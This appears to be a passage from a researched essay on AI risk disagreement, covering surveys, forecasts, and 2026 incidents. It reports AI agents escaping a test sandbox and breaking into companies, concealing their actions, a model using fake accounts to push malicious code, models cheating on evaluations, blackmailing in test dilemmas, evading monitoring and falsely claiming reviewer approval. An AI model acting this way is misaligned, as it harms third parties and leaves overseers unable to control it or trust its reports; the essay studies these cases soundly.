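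In the study's results, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. This differs slightly from the abstract, according to which only 21% had heard of it. Even so, the term is clearly obscure outside the safety field.

People who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises.

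That may be true, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a fellowship on AI risk, where they would have learned the vocabulary, and they presumably applied because they were already concerned. None of the seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average of 1.3 is too low. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, leaving them out would raise the 15% to roughly 22%. The gap would be smaller, but it would then depend on the answers of fewer than 20 people who knew the term.

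In any case, familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly with thinking the risks overstated (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in those answers. Knowing the term is also different from knowing the argument. Just over half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most of them had not learned the name for the idea.

Field ran a small experiment, a method that can separate cause from selection. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned texts and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts warned about AI or about technology more generally, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this step, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. A few pages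 may also be too little to change the mind of someone who has worked on AI for years.

### Two months of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not, and gave them much more than a few pages of material. It published the results the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were experts in the subject, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events of many kinds. The experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

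Neither group moved much towards the other, even after reading and debating the opposing case. Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024) reasonably concluded that a lack of information didn't explain their disagreement. The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed so strongly, so it can't show how a typical researcher would respond. But it is a serious problem for the view that all sceptics would worry if they understood the arguments.

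The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that learning the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

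The two groups were closer on the distant future. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance and the worried group a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) observed that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe over that period. They mainly doubted that it would come this century, so they disagreed with the worried group about urgency.

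Vox also reports a disagreement over the burden of proof. Those who regard extinction as an extraordinary claim want strong evidence before accepting it, while those who think it reckless to build machines smarter than humans want strong evidence of safety. Each side can read the same ambiguous evidence and conclude that the other has failed to make its case, so more familiarity with the arguments won't resolve the disagreement.

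### An evening at Harvard

An event at Harvard in March 2026 had a bigger effect on people who were new to the subject. Nate Soares spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, partly with objections collected beforehand, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered the same questions before and after the event.

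Participants chose from seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies could proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. However, most people (54 of 89) did not change their answer, while 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

| How much they already knew | People | Went up | Went down |
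|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Hearing the case probably made some newcomers more worried. But before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject did not give significantly higher probabilities than people who knew little, which is not what one would expect if familiarity were the main cause of concern. A link appeared only after the event, when people who were less familiar with the subject gave higher estimates. Someone who already knows an argument has less reason to change their mind on hearing it again.

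The study has serious limits. Attendees had chosen a talk with an alarming title, and only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic speak. Attendees answered straight after the event and may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The fall among experts amounts to two people. One of the study's two authors was also the speaker, which is a reason for others to repeat it.

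Familiarity with the arguments seems to matter most among people who have barely considered the subject. It explains much less about researchers who know the arguments and reject them, whose doubts are largely about what AI will be able to do and when.

### The record of recent forecasts

Some forecasts of AI progress can now be checked to see whether the people expecting fast progress have been right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed the predictions that 421 people had made for 2025. These forecasters were not typical of the field. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

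| What they forecast | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine learning problems (RE-Bench; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Security competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
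| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but were less accurate about some consequences. They underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because their starting figure was out of date. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and similar weapons from medium to high, which it did.

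Over one year, forecasters who expected machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so the results don't show which group is right about the longer run. Some people with long timelines agree with everyone else about how fast test scores will rise, but doubt that high scores mean a machine is close to doing a whole job. RE-Bench's problems, for instance, are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge codebases and many tasks at once.

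People with more conventional expectations have often underestimated AI progress. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, LEAP, how many of a set of hard programming problems the best model would solve. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of 15, so the jump looks more dramatic than it was, but the median forecast was still years too late.

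The panel made a similar mistake the following spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Experts forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of just over three hours. More than 80% of the improvement that experts expected by the end of the year had arrived in under three weeks.

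These errors make it harder to dismiss short timelines by appealing to expert opinion. But the same panel gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and superforecasters gave 2047. The definition was demanding, since a system had to outperform nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The 2050 date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Someone who held exactly the median views would give AGI a 50% chance overall only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). The panel's conditional medians were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so that would be in the late 2050s. As with the earlier question about "rapid" progress, the experts were forecasting when most panellists would agree that AGI exists, which might be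 some time after it is built.

The panel's expectations of AI's impact rose slightly between 2025 and 2026. Members who answered in both years rated the impact they expected by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

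### Mathematics and the longer wait

The panel answered before AI's major mathematical results of autumn 2026. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Bauschard (2026) reports in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* that in the same week Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs, five hours apart, of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation.

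These results refute the claim that AI can only repeat what people already know, at least in mathematics. They also helped persuade the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his timeline. He had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Machines can check answers in mathematics, and Patel thinks AI research is similar enough that progress will follow there too.

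The comparison is imperfect. A computer can check a finished proof without running an experiment on the world, but testing an idea for a better model may require an expensive training run that lasts months. Some improvements, such as better judgement about which problem to work on, have no automatic test. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also accepts that today's models are worse workers than their results suggest, because their inability to learn on the job limits their productivity.

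Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes one of the better-developed cases for longer timelines. In a debate with Daniel Kokotajlo (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

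Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how far AI could improve its own software with a fixed supply of chips and human data. Kokotajlo expects the improvement to continue long enough to overcome many of AI's present weaknesses, including how much data it needs to learn anything. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be confident of that. Chan and colleagues' estimates slightly favour an intelligence explosion, but they come from years when the supply of chips was growing fast.

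Erdil's longer forecast has become shorter. In early 2025, *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reported that he expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive rapid economic growth, because he thought acting independently was a much harder problem than specialised skill. His more recent median forecast for full automation is 2040, which is 14 years away. The two forecasts may not describe the same event, but the change is probably far too large for that to explain.

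Some of the most worried researchers have moved even further. According to Patel, Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, somebody will have a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. Erdil sounds relaxed by comparison, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% was not huge and that either figure calls for a serious plan. Even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within a few years is hardly a reason to put off safety research. The sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 exchange had differed by a factor of more than 160, but they were estimating the chance of catastrophe rather than capability, so the two gaps aren't directly comparable.

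### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-known evidence that AI systems can act beyond what people ask of them comes from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had loosened the safeguards that normally prevent this. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. They got onto the internet without human direction and looked for the answers to the test, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026). Axios reported that they had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs.

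The known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached some credentials and a small set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of changes to its public models. People mostly agree about what happened but disagree about what it means.

Cal Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, argues that OpenAI was careless because it connected a language model to software built for hacking, removed the usual restrictions, and let the combination run without supervision. The test's creators had already seen models ignore the suggested flaw and find another way in, so an odd plan was not surprising. Newport cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about this kind of accident, and that its staff were "unsurprised" when one happened. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that switching off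 safeguards was a human decision, and that talk of a rogue AI shifts some of the criticism away from the company.

Parmy Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, similarly objects to describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy. In her view, such words introduce unstated assumptions about sentience and distract from OpenAI's failure to install adequate safeguards.

Researchers who worry about AI can accept nearly all of this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* lists the mitigating facts, including that the safeguards were loosened and that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. It then argues that an AI doing what it was told, in a way nobody wanted, is how misalignment "was always going to work". In the field's most famous thought experiment, somebody asks an AI that is also neither malicious nor disobedient to make as many paperclips as possible,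 and it turns the whole world into paperclips.

The two sides disagree partly about the word "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Alan Woodward, a security specialist at the University of Surrey, says the agent did what people asked and cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks "rogue" is fair if it means behaviour far outside what OpenAI intended. He doesn't claim the model had malicious goals, but he rejects the idea that it merely followed instructions, since breaking into another company was clearly not an acceptable way to finish the task.

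The incident partly fits both "tool" and "agent" as Field's respondents used those ideas. OpenAI gave the agents their goal, as it would with a tool, but the agents chose the intermediate steps. Getting more access to score higher is a small example of instrumental convergence. Nothing in these accounts shows the agents trying to preserve themselves. Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether such a model would resist a shutdown that would lower its score.

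The incident is worse news for people who rely on an off switch, because somebody has to realise that they need to press it. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI seems to have discovered its own part in it only days later. Stokel-Walker reports that Stephen Casper of Harvard thinks monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and was struck that OpenAI announced it only after the incident.

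Later findings made the innocent explanation somewhat less plausible. Newport wrote soon after the disclosure, when the incident looked like a single test gone wrong, but Olson describes attacks that ran from May to late July. Connor Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, points to an August report by METR and Redwood Research and says the agents had concealed their misbehaviour. The concealment may still have an innocent explanation, since hackers in an exercise also try to avoid notice, and training on such exercises might reward it.

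Astral Codex Ten describes a second case, from Anthropic. A model came across the answers to a test it was taking while researchers were using a tool that translates some of its internal activity into words. The words were about how to hide the evidence. If the translation was accurate, the model had information that it was breaking a rule and went ahead anyway. This evidence is more specific than that from the break-in, where outsiders still can't tell whether the model represented its actions as forbidden.

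Newport's account explains well how the accident happened, but it justifies more worry than he expresses. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's staff knew the risk and ran the test anyway to catch up with Anthropic. If so, knowing how to contain an agent was not enough to make the company do it. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who used to work at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that labs have run tests like this for years. He thinks the models have become capable enough that a mistake in testing can harm real systems.

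The break-in seems to have persuaded some people whom arguments had not. Axios reported that Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and he later said that AI development might need to slow down while society adapts. Martin says that the break-in and a report on attempts to misuse Claude for bioweapons research alarmed leading people in the industry. No published survey compares the same researchers' answers to the same questions before and after July, so the size of the change is unknown.

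### Observations that would move each side

Kokotajlo and Erdil have both estimated the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029, and their figures can be treated as 50% and 20% respectively. Someone who now thinks each of them equally likely to be right should become about 71% confident in Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens by then (0.5 ÷ 0.7), and about 62% confident in Erdil's if it doesn't (0.8 ÷ 1.3). The absence of an explosion would therefore be evidence against short forecasts but wouldn't refute them.

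More specific observations could be more useful, and some could come sooner.

| Disputed question | What should worry the unworried | What should reassure the worried |
|---|---|---|
| Can software improvement feed on itself? | Progress keeps accelerating at a lab whose computing power has stopped growing | AI does most research tasks, but progress speeds up little because experiments or human decisions hold it back |
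| Do test results carry over to whole jobs? | AI agents run long research projects, including choosing the problems, with no loss of quality | Scores keep rising while labs still need as many researchers to direct the work |
| Do agents exceed their instructions only when people invite it? | An agent on an ordinary office task, with its safeguards on, breaks into another system or resists shutdown | More capable agents stay within their limits over many long tasks, including when they could gain by cheating |
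| Can ordinary security contain them? | Agents escape from environments that independent experts had judged secure | Outside experts repeatedly try and fail to get stronger agents to escape |

Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, so the first two rows could produce evidence within about a year. For 2027, Erdil predicts only AI that can beat any game on Steam, the video game store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI were doing all of the labs' research by then, his estimate of 2040 would look far too late.

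The evidence on autonomy will be harder to interpret. A sceptic could blame almost any escape on poor security, and some worried researchers would discount good behaviour from a model that was too weak to gain by misbehaving. It would help if both sides said before a test what security they would consider adequate and how capable an agent must be for its good behaviour to count as evidence. Outside evaluators would also need the full record of the agent's actions. After the most widely discussed accident in the field, Saxe had to say that he didn't know the details of how OpenAI had set up its test.

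## Evidence on tractability: whether safety research is making progress

The break-ins of 2026 showed that labs can't yet keep capable agents within bounds, but not whether research is bringing that any closer. "Progress" could mean at least four things here:

- models fail less often on tests
- a training method that works in one kind of situation also works in others
- researchers get better at detecting failures that a model's answers don't reveal
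- safety improves at least as fast as models' abilities and the amount of work people give them.

A developer can achieve the first without the others. Suppose a model blackmails people in 20% of tests, and its developer trains it on similar scenarios until the rate is zero. That result could mean that the model has become less inclined to harm people in general, that it has only learned to refuse in scenarios resembling those in its training, or that it has learned to recognise tests and behave well in them.

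The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate falls, if people give AI systems more tasks. An agent that cheats on 1% of a million tasks cheats 10,000 times. If its successor cheats on 0.5% of ten million tasks, it cheats 50,000 times, and it may be able to do more damage each time.

### Training a model on reasons

Some of the best evidence of progress comes from Anthropic's work on a failure it reported in 2025. Models from several companies sometimes took extreme actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns from emails that the man about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can threaten to expose him.

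In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of preventing this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The model had finished its initial training on text before Anthropic published the test scenarios, so it can't have learned about them from that training.

Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faces a similar temptation and resists it. This helped surprisingly little. When they used new examples in which the AI was more likely to discuss its ethical reasons for resisting, the failure rate fell much further.

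| What the training examples showed | Approximate size | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra examples | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising people about their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The last row is the best evidence that a training method can carry over to situations unlike its training examples. In those examples, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight asks the AI for advice. Although the AI only gave advice in training, the training changed how it acted when it faced the temptation itself and had the tools to act on it. This model also did better on a separate, broader audit than the models trained on examples where the AI itself was tempted.

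Training on examples similar to the test worked less well outside it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and the model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. Their willingness to report this about one of Anthropic's own models makes the positive results more credible.

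The training helped little unless the advice was good. Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, the failure rate was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training.

They also tested the idea that a model with too little relevant safety training falls back on the science fiction in its earlier training, where AIs often behave badly. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this idea. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. The benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, during which several earlier models had learned to cheat.

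These results are harder to apply to stronger systems. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues can't fully explain why the methods work. They also don't believe the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

### Cheating in tests and at work

Developers also haven't stopped models from cheating on tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that this included all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in AISI's security tests. A model counts towards that total whether it cheats often or rarely, so the result doesn't show how much progress developers have made. AISI adds that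 cheating can make a model seem able to do a difficult task when it has only exploited a flaw in the test.

Agents also misbehave in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions (about 170), and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in a similar number. Some sessions may fall into both groups. Some agents added code to a project without permission, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

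### Failures that a model does not reveal

A security test that AISI reported in August 2026 illustrates several of these difficulties. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

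Anthropic had probably trained Mythos 5 with the methods in *Teaching Claude Why*, which it had used on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three similar ones partly to poor security, and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its published reports on earlier models, so its researchers had detected the problem before it harmed anyone outside the company, but they had not managed to remove it.

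Newer models behaved better in tests, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may be more aware that they are being tested, in which case the results exaggerate the progress.

Researchers can look for this awareness inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, in ordinary words. They trained a second copy to recover the numbers from the description alone. The first copy has to put more information about the activity into its description to make the recovery more accurate.

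When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test, although its answers did not mention this. AI agents given this tool were also better at finding the fault in a deliberately misaligned model than agents given other tools. However, the training rewards descriptions from which the second copy can recover the numbers, even if those descriptions are false. A description can therefore sound plausible and be wrong, so they checked their main findings by other methods.

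Such tools are becoming more important as models' written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A lower failure rate on tests is weaker evidence of progress if the remaining failures are becoming harder to detect.

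Partly for this reason, a full explanation of how models work is no longer the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. The change is bad news for anyone who hoped to prove a model safe by understanding it completely. Partial understanding may still be useful, and Anthropic already uses tools based on it to monitor its models, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

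Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, which reported in May that some training generalized and some didn't. But Lindsey was writing seven months later, and training that generalized well had evidently not become the norm.

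### Low risk because the models are limited

Companies also publish general arguments that their models are safe enough to use. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had not discovered. It gave four arguments, including its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. Each argument alone supported only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

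Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons, but these might all fail for the same reason. A model that behaved well because it recognised tests would produce reassuring alignment results, and if earlier models had done the same, Anthropic's experience with them would be misleading too. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

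METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

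The review was fairly brief and relied on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let it appear without redactions, so company pressure is unlikely to explain the review's criticisms.

If METR is right, the risk will rise as models improve unless the safeguards and the training improve too. Nobody outside the labs can measure well whether they are keeping up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*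 (2026) reported that both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained very uncertain about how much AI was speeding up that research, even with the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version.

### Optimistic and pessimistic readings

Optimists and pessimists often agree about today's models and disagree mostly about whether lessons from them will hold for much stronger ones. Evan Hubinger writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that if he had to choose, he would probably pick the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a typical person would reach after the same process. He is still very worried about future models.

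Optimists see the advice experiment as a sign that models can learn principles and apply them in situations their training didn't cover. If principles carry over from conversations to actions, they may also carry over from one generation of models to the next. Each generation also gives researchers a chance to find what no longer works before the stakes rise again.

A pessimist sees an experiment on a model that had little to gain from deceiving anyone and whose behaviour people could still check. No safe test can reproduce the situation of a model that could overpower its developers, which is one reason some researchers want to halt development. Anthropic also concedes in its report that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger.

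Good results on present models do little to persuade pessimists, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a new alignment method has a 90% chance of working on today's models if the optimists are right, and an 80% chance if the pessimists are right, since pessimists expect most of the trouble later. Someone who finds both views equally likely should raise the probability of the optimists' view from 50% to 53% if the method works (0.9 ÷ 1.7) and lower it to 33% if it fails (0.1 ÷ 0.3), so under these assumptions a failure today is much more informative than a success.

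The same difference affects how people read METR's review. Its explanation for the low risk can reassure optimists, who see time to improve the methods while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Pessimists focus instead on the fact that the company's safety measures have not yet been tested on the systems they are meant for.

### Having AI do alignment research

The labs hope to keep pace by automating safety research along with their other work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that this becomes more important as AI takes over building AI. Automation is attractive because skilled researchers are scarce, while a lab can run as many copies of a capable model as its chips allow.

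In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents could reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as deception, flattery and complying with prompts designed to bypass safeguards. They built the agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each one a single fault. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and used benchmark scores to look for a better method.

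The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults and largely preserved the model's general abilities. They also worked on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues had held back, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Giving the agents the humans' ideas as a starting point did not help.

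The people in the comparison had only eight hours, so it is weak evidence of what they could have done in a month. But it suggests that AI can already take over a useful part of alignment work, where a benchmark can measure whether a fix has succeeded.

Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because a benchmark makes work on them comparatively safe to automate. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks where people have to judge the result themselves, because they may miss its errors. Learning to supervise systems more capable than people and finding out what a model knows but has not revealed are both tasks of this kind, and both are central to controlling superintelligence. Anthropic's announcement of the study dropped "well-characterized" from its title, although the result applies only to well-characterized faults.

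Even a good benchmark can mislead. Agents that keep whatever raises a score may find methods that improve little besides the score, as happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The held-back benchmark and the simulated conversations are sensible precautions, but they would not catch a fault that none of the tests measured.

Checking also limits how much automation can multiply human effort. Suppose checking takes a fifth of the staff time in a research project. If AI did the rest instantly, the same staff could complete at most five times as many projects. To do more, they would have to check less carefully or let AI do some of the checking.

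AI reviewers would have their own problems. If automated researchers misrepresented success as often as the coding agents did, about 20 of every 1,000 projects would contain severe misrepresentations. Some of those coding agents lied about having a reviewer's approval, so people would have to get each verdict directly from the reviewer. Reviewers and researchers built from the same model might also overlook the same mistakes, even if neither cheated.

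Supporters of automation can answer that checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it, and that people can repeat a suspicious experiment without trusting whoever proposed it. Researchers can also practise on problems with known answers. Anthropic had earlier set Claude to find ways for weak models to supervise the training of stronger ones. Researchers can examine both models afterwards to see how well the supervision worked, which would be hard if people were supervising a superintelligence. The experiment is useful only if the two situations are similar enough, so optimists and pessimists will disagree about it for the same reason as before.

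### Results that would count against each reading

The optimistic reading would be weaker if methods stopped working from one generation of models to the next. Anthropic could test this by settling on its advice training before building a new model, then applying it unchanged and checking whether it still prevents misbehaviour in new situations. If the training became much less effective, that would suggest researchers had been learning about particular models rather than about alignment. The optimistic reading would also be weaker if people rechecked a random sample of automated alignment research and found serious errors that the benchmarks had missed.

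If the same method kept working without changes over several generations of models, and on faults nobody knew about when it was developed, pessimists would have to explain why. They would also find it harder to argue that models will soon be able to hide their failures if investigators kept succeeding in blind audits as models became more capable. In these audits, one team gives a model a hidden goal and another has to find it without help.

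The disagreement between AISI and Anthropic is narrow enough to investigate now. They could rerun the security test on the newer models, this time without a connection to real systems, and use internal monitoring to separate runs in which a model seems to recognise that it is being tested from runs in which it doesn't. If the newer models behaved well only when they seemed to recognise the test, better training would be a poor explanation for their improvement.

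## Why people in the field hold mixed views

Researchers can take jobs in AI safety without first deciding whether the research will succeed. Some do the work despite doubting its urgency, its methods or its framing, while others help build AI even though they are afraid of it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is one of the latter. In *An Alien Mind*, he describes a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they could scale up the training of reasoning models. The two spent the night at the office, wondering how to alert people to the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves". Three years later, he worries that nobody is prepared for what could follow, yet he still directs research towards AI that improves itself.

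### Doing safety work despite doubts

A fairly small chance of catastrophe can justify a career spent reducing it. In the earlier example, research that removed one hundredth of a 1% extinction risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation. If 10,000 people spent their careers on that research, each would save an average of 80 lives, which is more than most people can expect to save in any job. Someone could accept this calculation and still expect AI to turn out well and most safety projects to fail.

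Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction much higher, at 10% or more, and calls that "ridiculously high", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Still, someone who put the risk at exactly 10% would think survival nine times as likely as extinction.

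Researchers can also accept the problem but distrust the current solutions. Pachocki describes two main ways of training a model to behave well, and finds a weakness in each. Developers can reward good conduct while the model learns to complete tasks, but this works reliably only in situations similar to those in training. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into computers. Developers can also train the model on texts that encourage good values, but enough later training on very hard tasks can teach it to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

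These doubts are a reason to do more research, just as the lack of a cure is a reason to study a disease. Evan Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he leads the team whose job is to find one.

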